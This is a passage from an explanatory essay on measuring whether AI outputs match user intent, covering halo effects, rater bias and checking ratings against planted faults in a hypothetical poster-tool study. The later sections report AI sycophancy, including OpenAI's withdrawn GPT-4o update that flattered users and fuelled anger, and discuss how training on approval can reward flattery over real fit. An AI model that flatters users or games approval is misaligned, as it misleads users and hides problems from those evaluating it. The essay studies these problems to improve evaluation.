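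Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, add that raters with different standards can still produce the same correlation. In their example, a football player likes hearty men and admires brawn, while a drama student likes wit and a lean, ascetic look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, both raters will give the men they like high marks for looks. The two raters will prefer different men, and their judgements of likeability and looks need not have influenced each other.

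Researchers who study ratings of people call a real link between qualities "true halo" and a false one "halo error". In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the real link between the qualities varied widely. Only extreme differences in that link reliably changed the correlations between ratings, and people overestimated the link only when it was weak. The 1993 review *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* concluded that these correlations mix true halo and halo error so thoroughly that applied researchers should stop using them to measure halo.

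### Changing one quality and leaving the rest alone

An experiment can show that one quality affects ratings of another, which a correlation alone can't. Nisbett and Wilson showed 118 students an interview with a Belgian instructor who spoke English with a strong accent. Half saw a version in which he was warm and respectful towards students, and half saw one in which he was cold and distrustful. Students who saw the warm version liked him much more (5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale). Most of them also found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Ratings of his mannerisms and accent shifted in the same direction.

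He might have smiled more in the warm version, which would have made him better looking. To check, the researchers showed both versions without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in each. This check makes the result convincing, although a silent film can't show whether his accent changed.

The poster team could do something similar by taking finished posters and making a second version of each with duller colours and a coarser texture, leaving the words, musicians and setting unchanged. Some of the posters would have the wrong date. Each rater would see only one version of any poster.

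| Why the ratings correlate | "Fits the brief" when only the polish drops | Wrong dates that raters overlook |
|---|---|---|
| The qualities occur together | Stays the same | Equally many on both copies |
| The questions overlap | Drops | Equally many on both copies |
| Halo effect | Drops | More on the polished copy |

The date matters because nobody should count attractive colours as part of getting a date right. But a date is also easy to check, so a weak halo might affect vaguer judgements and not this one. In that case, the team could define "fits the brief" more precisely and repeat the test. If the drop disappears, the wording probably caused it.

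Removing the band's name from half of the correctly dated posters would show how large the effect is. Suppose posters with the name average 6.1 for fit when polished and 5.5 when dull, while those without it average 4.3 and 3.7. Polish then raises the rating by 0.6 points and the name raises it by 1.8. If tool B's posters are more polished than tool A's by about the same amount, a 0.6-point lead in fit could come entirely from polish. The team would have to leave out any requirement that the change in polish really affects, such as a "slightly shabby" mood, which dull colours might suit.

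### Assertive answers and overlooked errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo ran the best-known experiments of this kind on generated text in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023). The models they used are now several generations old, but the results are more about the raters than the models.

In the first experiment, crowd workers checked 900 texts, mostly written by models, for ten kinds of error. Other workers rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much less effect, so a model could score well overall despite making many of them. The second experiment suggests that workers missed most of the factual errors, which may partly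 explain why those errors had so little effect on the score.

Hosking and colleagues also included answers that a model had written for a different request. These answers were irrelevant but no less factually accurate, yet workers marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. The instructions had told workers to judge each error separately and said that a correct but irrelevant answer should pass on factuality. The researchers suspect that workers quickly decided an answer was bad and then expected to find errors in it. Some workers may also have read "factually incorrect" as "the wrong answer to this question", which would make factuality overlap in meaning with relevance.

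In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models instructions about style, one to answer authoritatively and persuasively and another to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers looked for errors without seeing these instructions, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style of answer | Factual errors according to crowd workers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
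|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while the crowd workers found the fewest in them. The same was true of misrepresentations of the request. A team relying on crowd workers would have concluded that telling a model to sound authoritative halves its factual errors.

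The style instructions changed more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong, and people also tended to rate complex answers as more assertive. The researchers' check partly corrects for this by giving each style its own benchmark, but the percentages suggest that they checked only about 50 to 60 answers per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing. The safer conclusion is that workers reported far fewer errors in assertive answers, although there is no sign that these answers contained fewer.

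### Delay, confidence labels and length

Experiments with newer models show that one quality can sway ratings of another without a halo effect. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with GPT-4o. The three groups were designed to differ only in whether answers began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers as less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11). They also rated the answers as less useful after 2 seconds (6.19) than after 9 (6.44). Delay had no significant effect on ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding or trust, or on whether the answers met expectations.

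If annoyance at a slow tool spread to everything else, the long delays should have lowered the ratings, but they didn't. Some people seem to have taken the delay as evidence of effort. Of the 140 who noticed a delay and described its effect, 43 said that the AI seemed to be thinking or processing. The result for usefulness is weak, because it wouldn't remain significant after correcting for the seven ratings tested. Still, Tan and colleagues cite an earlier study of image tools in which users sometimes gave identical pictures higher ratings after a longer wait. The poster team should therefore be careful with the known-groups test that adds a delay before each picture, because the delay might lower satisfaction with the session but raise ratings of the poster.

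Confidence labels also affect judgements through what people infer from them. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with various signs of confidence, with sources or with neither. The signs slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Relying on a confidence label can be reasonable, since a well-calibrated one carries information about accuracy, but people disagreed about what the labels meant. In a separate set of eight interviews, one person assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer.

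Explanations may be riskier than labels. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

The evidence on length is less clear. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people to judge 15 answers from GPT-5 to critical-thinking questions. The researchers had planted errors in seven of the answers to see whether people would notice them. Participants had an estimated 25% chance of rejecting a faulty answer if it was short, 54% if it was of medium length and 31% if it was long. But each question came with an answer of only one length, and there were only two or three faulty answers per length on average. The medium-length ones may have had more obvious errors. To isolate the effect of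 length, the researchers would have needed short, medium and long versions of the same faulty answer.

Formatting seems to matter less than length, though the evidence is indirect because it comes from automatic models trained to predict which answers people prefer. In *WorldPM* (2025), adjusting for length changed the results on subjective tests more than adjusting for formatting did.

Rewriting a whole text changes many qualities at once, so it's hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had revised, especially for clarity and excitement. They also slightly preferred them for authenticity, which the model's instructions hadn't directly mentioned. The clearer writing may have swayed readers' judgments of authenticity through a halo effect, or the revision may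 have directly made the texts seem more authentic.

### What drives the overall score for a picture

If a study reports only an overall score, it matters which quality that score mostly reflects. *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,911 ratings of 3,637 pictures from four image generators. The prompts described everyday and ceremonial scenes in ten countries, and three people from the country concerned rated each picture. They scored it on whether it matched both what the prompt stated and what the culture would lead them to expect. For example, a picture of a Hindu wedding might show the bride and groom but leave out the sacred fire. Raters gave less than full marks for this match 44% of the time. In about half of those cases they faulted only something the prompt stated, in 31% only something unstated, and in 18% both.

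The overall score correlated at 0.68 with this alignment rating and at 0.45 with image quality. Nayak and colleagues conclude that people care more about faithfulness to the prompt than about visual appeal, but note that earlier work, in which people compared pictures side by side, often found the reverse.

The format could explain the difference. Two pictures made from the same simple prompt may both show everything it asks for, so raters can choose between them only on quality. When people rate single pictures from many prompts, alignment varies more and so has more influence on the overall score.

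The order of the questions could matter too. Nayak and colleagues' raters judged alignment first. If they found a problem, they marked the words the picture didn't depict and explained what was wrong. They gave the overall score last. Hosking and colleagues found that this kind of order affects scores. Their error-checkers also rated overall quality, and those ratings correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than ratings from people who hadn't seen the list of errors. A rater who has just described a missing sacred fire will probably remember it when giving the overall score.

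The prompts and raters may also have made alignment seem unusually important. A person from the country in question is likely to care more about a wrongly depicted ceremony than a stranger would about a missing bench. The two ratings also overlapped, since raters who marked a picture down for quality often called it "unnatural", and Nayak and colleagues found that they typically used this word for scenes that were implausible in that culture. Raters agreed slightly less about quality (alpha 0.28) than about alignment (0.32), but this difference in reliability doesn't explain much, because a rough adjustment for it raises 0.45 only to about 0.48.

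*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) reports the opposite result from a side-by-side study. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images on aesthetics, style, visual artifacts, anatomy, composition and whether the requested objects were present, and gave an overall preference. The overall preference correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the objects, and its correlation with aesthetics was among the strongest. The study differs from *CulturalFrames* in its raters, prompts and models as well as its format, so it doesn't show that the format caused the difference in results.

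The same person answered all seven questions about each pair, so these correlations may include a halo effect, where someone who prefers the left-hand picture overall prefers its anatomy for that reason. Parthasarathy and colleagues found much weaker links between the attributes in GPT-4o's ratings, and suggest that language models haven't learned to relate the attributes as people do. That may be right, but it assumes that the human pattern is correct. GPT-4o's ratings might instead have been less affected by a halo, or they might have been noisier, since they agreed only weakly with people's.

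The poster team could test the effects of rating format and question order by dividing raters into four groups. Two groups would rate single posters and two would compare pairs. Within each format, one group would give the overall judgement before the detailed questions and the other would give it after. If the link between alignment and the overall score is strong only when the overall question comes last, much of that link comes from the questionnaire.

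### Who the rater thinks wrote it

The effect of authorship is easy to isolate because a researcher can change the label without changing the text. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used 30 exercises by the French writer Raymond Queneau, who retold one incident on a bus in many styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each. The researchers randomly assigned 556 people to see no labels, true labels or swapped labels, and asked which version better matched the named style. They gave 13 AI models the same task. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

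| Labels | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped, so that GPT-4's text appears to be Queneau's | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People chose the same texts 13.7 percentage points more often when the labels were swapped. Without labels, people significantly preferred GPT-4's versions, but with true labels they had no significant preference.

The labels named Queneau and his translator, so some of the effect on people may come from a literary reputation rather than from human authorship. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") and found a similar bias, but they tested only the AI models this time.

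An author label may sway raters less when the task has a clear rule they can check. One exercise was to avoid the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. People chose that version 12 times out of 31 when it was correctly credited to GPT-4 and 6 times out of 33 when it was credited to Queneau. His name didn't make people choose it more often, though these numbers are small.

### Remedies and what they cost

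Asking raters whether they were influenced doesn't help. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's students denied that liking the instructor had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version thought the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Telling raters to keep their judgements separate is worthwhile, but Hosking and colleagues' workers had clear instructions and still reported extra factual errors in irrelevant answers.

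Using different raters for each quality prevents a person's rating of one from influencing their rating of another. If each of the 128 posters needs ten ratings on each of two qualities, using separate raters doubles the number of times someone has to look at a poster, from 1,280 to 2,560. Raters can still be swayed by a quality they aren't asked to rate. Hosking and colleagues used different people to rate assertiveness and to look for errors. The error-checkers could still see an answer's tone, and they missed more errors in assertive answers.

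Participants rating their own posters have to answer every question themselves. *Performance Appraisal Part 2*, a chapter in an open textbook, advises supervisors to rate different traits at separate times. The poster team could show the poster again a day or two after the other questions and ask about perceptual quality then. Some participants won't come back, and others may have changed their minds by then.

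In Hosking and colleagues' study, people who saw that an answer didn't match the request found other faults in it as well. This is a further reason to hide the prompt from raters who don't need it. However, hiding the prompt can make a text output impossible to check, as with an answer that says only "Yes, since 1947."

Hiding authorship has little downside in a comparison between tools, and the team should also avoid telling participants which tool it built. Hiding authorship is less suitable if the team wants to know how the public will receive posters openly presented as AI-made. People will then respond partly to the label, so the team should test the posters with and without it.

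Matching answers for length is hard because shortening an answer removes particular kinds of content. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), researchers cut 519 long answers to match a set of much shorter ones. The share with a clarifying question fell from 33.7% to 8.7%, with hedges from 51.5% to 23.5%, and with lists from 58.0% to 15.2%. A rater comparing the cut answers with the originals would be judging all these changes together.

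A team can instead leave the answers alone and adjust for length in the analysis. For comparisons, this means adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

log(P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)) = qᵢ − qⱼ + b(Lᵢ − Lⱼ)

Here L is an answer's length and b is how much raters favour longer answers, which the program estimates along with the quality values q. This adjustment keeps the hedges and questions, but it treats all the benefit of length as bias. If one model's answers are longer because they cover more of what the user asked, the adjustment makes that model's q too low. It is best to report the results with and without the adjustment.

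Asking raters about specific faults before they give a score makes them look for problems they might otherwise miss. Hosking and colleagues found that it also ties the overall score more closely to the listed faults. That is useful if the score should reflect those faults, but it makes the score poor evidence of what people care about unprompted. The poster team wants both kinds of score, so one group of outside raters could give an overall score straight away while another checks the requirements first.

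Replacing people with language models may not solve this problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, at first found at least as much halo in the models as in trained human markers. When the researchers compared them using the same marking scheme, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human marker, but that is a weak standard. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, the labels swayed the AI models two and a half times as much as they swayed people.

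## Checking users' ratings against what the output contains

A participant can sincerely answer 7 to "This poster is what I want" without noticing that the date is wrong. Careful wording can't prevent this mistake, so the team has to compare the ratings with the posters.

### Feeling understood and accepting faulty plans

In a November 2026 experiment, Zheng and colleagues put known faults into a chatbot's plans, which made it possible to compare users' ratings with what the plans contained. Each of the 180 participants made three everyday decisions with the chatbot, such as choosing a smart lock, a flat or a car. Half got a plan straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

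Every decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week, but people could choose to fit it themselves or have someone else do it. The researchers prepared paragraphs for every combination, so a plan could follow either preference while meeting or breaking the requirement. One faulty paragraph recommended fitting the lock yourself with a mounting bracket that would take two weeks to arrive.

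Everyone received one sound plan and two plans that each broke one requirement. For people who answered questions, one fault was in a part the chatbot had asked about and the other was in the part it hadn't. The requirements stayed on screen next to the plan, and people were told to check the plan against them while considering their own preferences. The faults were still hard to spot. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement and only one a factual error, so the main study used only broken requirements.

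After reading a plan, people either accepted it unchanged or selected the parts they wanted changed and wrote a request to the chatbot. At the end, the researchers explained each planted fault and asked whether people had noticed it.

| Measure | No questions | Questions | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant understood my requirements and preferences (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
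| I was satisfied with this assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |
| Average time reading a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Accepted a sound plan unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 66% | No |
| Named the fault in a request | 38% | 30% | No |
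| Said afterwards that they had noticed the fault | 50% | 40% | No |
| I could communicate what mattered to me (1–7) | 5.5 | 5.6 | No |
| The plans reflected what I was looking for (1–7) | 5.0 | 5.4 | No |
| The plan was useful (1–7) | 5.4 | 5.6 | No |

Trust in the assistant, the mental effort of judging a plan and the use of its sources didn't differ significantly either.

These results don't prove that the questions made people worse at spotting faults. Requirements were broken at the same rate in both groups' plans, but people who answered questions got plans that fitted their stated preferences better, so they had good reason to be more satisfied. If the chatbot had asked about a preference, the plan followed the answer; otherwise, a program picked one of the two options at random.

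The better fit also complicates the figures for accepting faulty plans. If someone in the group without questions wants a professional to fit the lock, but the plan tells them to do it themselves, they will ask for a change. They then won't count as accepting a faulty plan, even if they never noticed the two-week wait. People asked for changes based on preference for 19% of plans when they hadn't answered questions and 11% when they had. Answering questions also raised acceptance about as much for sound plans (15 percentage points) as for faulty ones (13 points). So people who answered questions seem to have been about as good as the other group at telling sound plans from faulty ones, but more willing to accept both.

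People who answered questions did worse on the three measures that concern the fault more directly: leaving the paragraph unchanged, naming the fault and noticing it. These differences could be due to chance, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a larger sample to estimate effects of this size.

Stronger evidence comes from within the group that answered questions. People in this group named 23% of faults in parts the chatbot had asked about, compared with 37% in the part it hadn't. They also left the faulty paragraph unchanged more often when the chatbot had asked about that part (72% against 59%). Both differences are significant. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question may make that part of the decision feel settled, or that people may look less closely at a paragraph that follows their choice. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. A follow-up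 could collect everyone's preferences a week before the task, then give some people plans that match those preferences without asking them any questions.

The higher rating for feeling understood was partly accurate, because the chatbot had learned two of the person's preferences. But the statement also mentioned requirements, and in both groups two out of three plans broke one, so the half-point increase does not mean that fewer plans did. People did rate individual faulty plans as less useful than sound ones, but only by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale.

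Some people seem to have accepted faults knowingly. Those who later said they had noticed the fault still left the paragraph unchanged 24% of the time, perhaps because the deadline was imaginary or because they wanted to avoid writing a request. Some may also have missed the fault and come to believe they had noticed it once the researchers explained it.

### How much time a tool seems to save

People can misjudge a tool even after many hours with it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. They calculated the effect of AI as

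effect = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but according to the recorded times, it had increased it by 19%.

The recorded times also came from the programmers, who reported them task by task, so their overall impression conflicted with their own reports. Nobody did the same task both ways, so they had to estimate the time saved by imagining how long the work would otherwise have taken. The poster participants would have to guess in the same way if the questionnaire asked how much time the tool had saved, because each uses only one tool.

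The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task times by 18% for ten of the original programmers and by 4% for 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Leaving out such tasks understates AI's benefit, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

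Giving everyone the same task avoids that problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people tried to make a program run faster with help from one of two Anthropic models. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a 1.8-times speed-up over the older model, but it doesn't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

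Self-reports about time are also sensitive to wording. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Both can be true, because AI might let a researcher build a chart in minutes that would have taken a day, even though the chart wasn't worth a day's work. Some of the highest estimates of value look exaggerated. METR examined seven people who had put the increase at ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain.

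If the poster team wants to ask about time anyway, it should specify the comparison, such as "How long would it have taken you to make an equally good poster without this tool?" Users will still have to guess, but they will all be estimating the same thing.

### Answers that take the user's side

Some faults make an output more pleasant. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants, on how sycophancy affects people.

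In the first experiment, 804 people read about a personal conflict and imagined being the person who had asked an AI about it. The conflicts came from an online forum whose members had judged that person to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI answer that either supported the person or agreed with the forum. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to take the user's side and another not to.

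In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9% higher, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise try to resolve the conflict. After the live chats, belief in being right was 1.04 points higher on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot, and willingness to repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower.

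Whether the higher quality ratings were mistaken depends on what people wanted. Those looking for reassurance got it, but anyone who wanted an outside opinion got an answer less likely to consider the other person's point of view, and might not notice the omission. In the live chats, the researchers had no independent way to tell who was right, and they asked about intentions rather than checking whether anyone apologised. Still, the experiments show that taking the user's side can raise the rating of an answer whose advice other people would reject.

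A poster tool could likewise raise its ratings without changing the posters, by calling each idea a perfect choice for a jazz night. The team should turn off such comments in both tools or test them separately.

### When approval becomes a training signal

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, much more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

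OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what the company thinks went wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model answers prompts, one or more reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

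The standard test results before release generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

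OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so this isn't a controlled experiment. The company also described its explanation as an early assessment. But the evaluation had a clear weakness, because OpenAI trained the model partly on users' approval and then relied on users' approval to decide whether the training had worked. If people give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them, testing the model on their approval can't reveal a problem with training it on their approval.

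Questionnaire scores carry the same risk. Suppose the poster team tries many versions of tool B and keeps the one with the highest score for perceived intent alignment. Each version's score can be written as

R = F + G

Here F is the part that comes from how well the posters fit what people wanted, and G is everything else that raises the score, such as praise or the feeling of being consulted. If F and G vary independently and follow normal distributions, the share of the winner's lead that comes from better fit is, on average,

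Var(F) / (Var(F) + Var(G))

where Var means the variance across versions. If both parts vary equally, half of the lead comes from better fit. If G has four times the variance of F, only a fifth does. The winning version will usually be better than average on fit, but by less than its score suggests.

Training a model on the score can be riskier than choosing between finished versions, because training may raise G in ways that no designer thought of. It could even make the fit worse, if the same change raised G by more than it lowered F. For example, a tool might learn to ask questions because people like being asked, whether or not it uses the answers.

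Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, link similar problems with benchmarks to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The poster team can reduce this risk by keeping some checks out of the design process. For example, it could use the ratings to develop tool B and count broken requirements only in the final study, with new participants.

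### Checking the output and watching what people do

The most direct check is to score each poster against its written brief. Outside raters already do this in the poster study, and participants can do it too when they see their briefs again after the questionnaire. If a participant and a rater disagree about the date, the team can look at the poster, but the team should go with the participant's judgement on whether the mood is shabby enough.

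Researchers can test how carefully people check outputs by planting errors in them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. People caught 82% of figures with errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of those that broke a rule in the instructions. How many errors people catch depends heavily on the kind of error, so a study should plant several kinds.

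Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They flagged fewer of the wrong figures than the other half did, but also fewer of the right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The poster study should let people flag a fault with one click and explain it later, so that they aren't discouraged from reporting faults. Zheng and colleagues' participants had to write a request after selecting a paragraph, which may have increased acceptance in both groups.

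Beck and colleagues also found that a bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect. People with favourable views of AI missed more errors than sceptics did, so participants in a study that recruits mostly AI enthusiasts may miss many errors.

To test how carefully people check their posters, the poster team could show each person a "printer's proof" to approve or correct after they complete the questionnaire. The team shouldn't alter a poster before its owner rates it, because the ratings would then partly reflect the team's errors. Half of the proofs would match the finished poster, and the other half would each contain one new error, such as 13 March instead of 12 March. The unaltered proofs would show how often people flag something when the team has changed nothing. Because the team would plant the same kinds of error in both tools' posters, a difference in how many people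 catch them would suggest that one tool's users check less carefully. Afterwards, the team would have to explain the change and give everyone the correct file.

With 64 people per tool, only 32 would see an altered proof, so the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was around 33 percentage points. To detect a difference between 50% and 40%, the team would need about 385 altered proofs per tool. The team could get more data from the same people by having them also check several posters made for strangers, although they might check those less carefully than their own.

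Logs can show problems that appear after someone accepts an output. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events from 718 firms. They found that AI coding agents made programmers more productive, but code reviews took longer and a larger share of updates needed revision. A satisfaction survey given only to the people who wrote the code could miss the extra work for reviewers.

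The team could record whether people download their poster files, what they edit, and whether they print the posters or send them to anyone. Correcting the date is good evidence that the tool broke a requirement, whereas changing a shade of blue may be a matter of taste. An unedited poster is harder to interpret because its owner may be happy with it, not know how to edit it, or have abandoned it. Hegemann and colleagues, who developed the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, point out that observing someone accept an output doesn't establish why they accepted it. Whether people use the poster is also better evidence than whether they return to the tool, since Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot.

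Finally, the team should repeat the intent questions after people have used their posters. Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that evaluations should follow what happens to users over time, including how well they manage without the AI afterwards. Two weeks later, the team could ask participants who had a real concert to advertise whether anyone misread the poster, what they had to fix and whether it is still what they want. Some people won't reply, and those who were disappointed may be less likely to. Attendance may also affect the answers, because someone whose concert drew few people might blame a good poster. Factual questions about corrections and misreadings are less prone to this bias than a new overall rating.

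### When tool B wins on ratings and ties on requirements

Suppose the poster study produces these invented results.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived intent alignment (1–7) | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Written requirements met, out of five | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Perceived intent alignment when the poster met all five (24 people per tool) | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Perceived intent alignment when it missed at least one (40 people per tool) | 4.7 | 5.6 |

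If the number of requirements met has a standard deviation of 1.0, the 95% interval for the difference between the tools runs from −0.35 to +0.35. So although the tools tied, tool B could still be meeting one extra requirement for about one in three participants. That difference would be too small to detect but large enough to matter to those people.

The last two rows show that Tool B's entire lead comes from people whose posters missed at least one requirement. If the lead had been just as large among posters that met all five, people overlooking missing requirements couldn't explain it. As it is, that is one of several possible explanations. The comparison within each row is also not fully random, because the tools could have affected whose posters ended up in it.

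| Possible reading | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Tool B's users overlooked more faults | They mark fewer of the clear faults, and their ratings fall further when they see the faults |
| Tool B satisfied more unwritten wishes | Its users name fewer missing or unwanted things, and its lead remains after they see the faults |
| Answering questions made people feel understood | Some of the lead remains in a test where tool B asks its questions but ignores the answers |
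| Tool B's posters were more polished | The lead shrinks among posters that outside raters find equally attractive |
| Tool B met the requirements that mattered most | Tool B leads on requirements once the team weights them by importance |

More than one of these explanations could be true. To find out how much of the lead comes from overlooked faults, the team could list the clear faults, such as wrong dates and misspelt names, and leave out debatable ones such as mood. Suppose each tool's posters contain 40 clear faults. When users check their own posters against their briefs, tool A's users mark 32 of these faults and tool B's users mark 22.

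The team then shows everyone which requirements their poster met and missed, and asks the intent questions again. The average falls from 5.2 to 5.0 for tool A and from 5.8 to 5.3 for tool B, which cuts tool B's lead from 0.6 to 0.3. This suggests that about half of the lead came from faults people had missed. The estimate is rough because some people may lower their rating just to match what they think the researcher expects. Tool B's users also learn about more faults they had missed, so this pressure could affect them more.

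The team could also ask users whether each fault they missed needs fixing. Suppose tool B's users want to fix 12 of their 18 missed faults before printing and don't mind the other six. The 12 show that the original ratings were too high, while the other six suggest that the brief included things the users didn't need.

### What the checklist misses

The tie could reflect a weakness of the checklist. Tool B's questions may have uncovered wishes that nobody wrote down, in which case its users might be right to give higher ratings.

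Zheng and colleagues' experiment supports this reply. The researchers planted the same number of faults in each group's plans, so a checklist of the fixed requirements would give both groups the same average score. But the plans that followed people's answers suited them better, and people asked for fewer changes based on preference. A researcher who checked only for broken requirements would have missed this benefit of asking questions.

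The reply works for unwritten wishes but not for a wrong date, because a participant who loves the lettering may still have to reprint fifty posters. The team also shouldn't average the rating and the checklist score into one number, because the average wouldn't show whether a poster got the date or the mood wrong. It should report the original rating, the requirements met and the rating people gave after seeing the faults. If tool B keeps its lead in that last rating, its users value something in their posters more than the requirements the posters missed.
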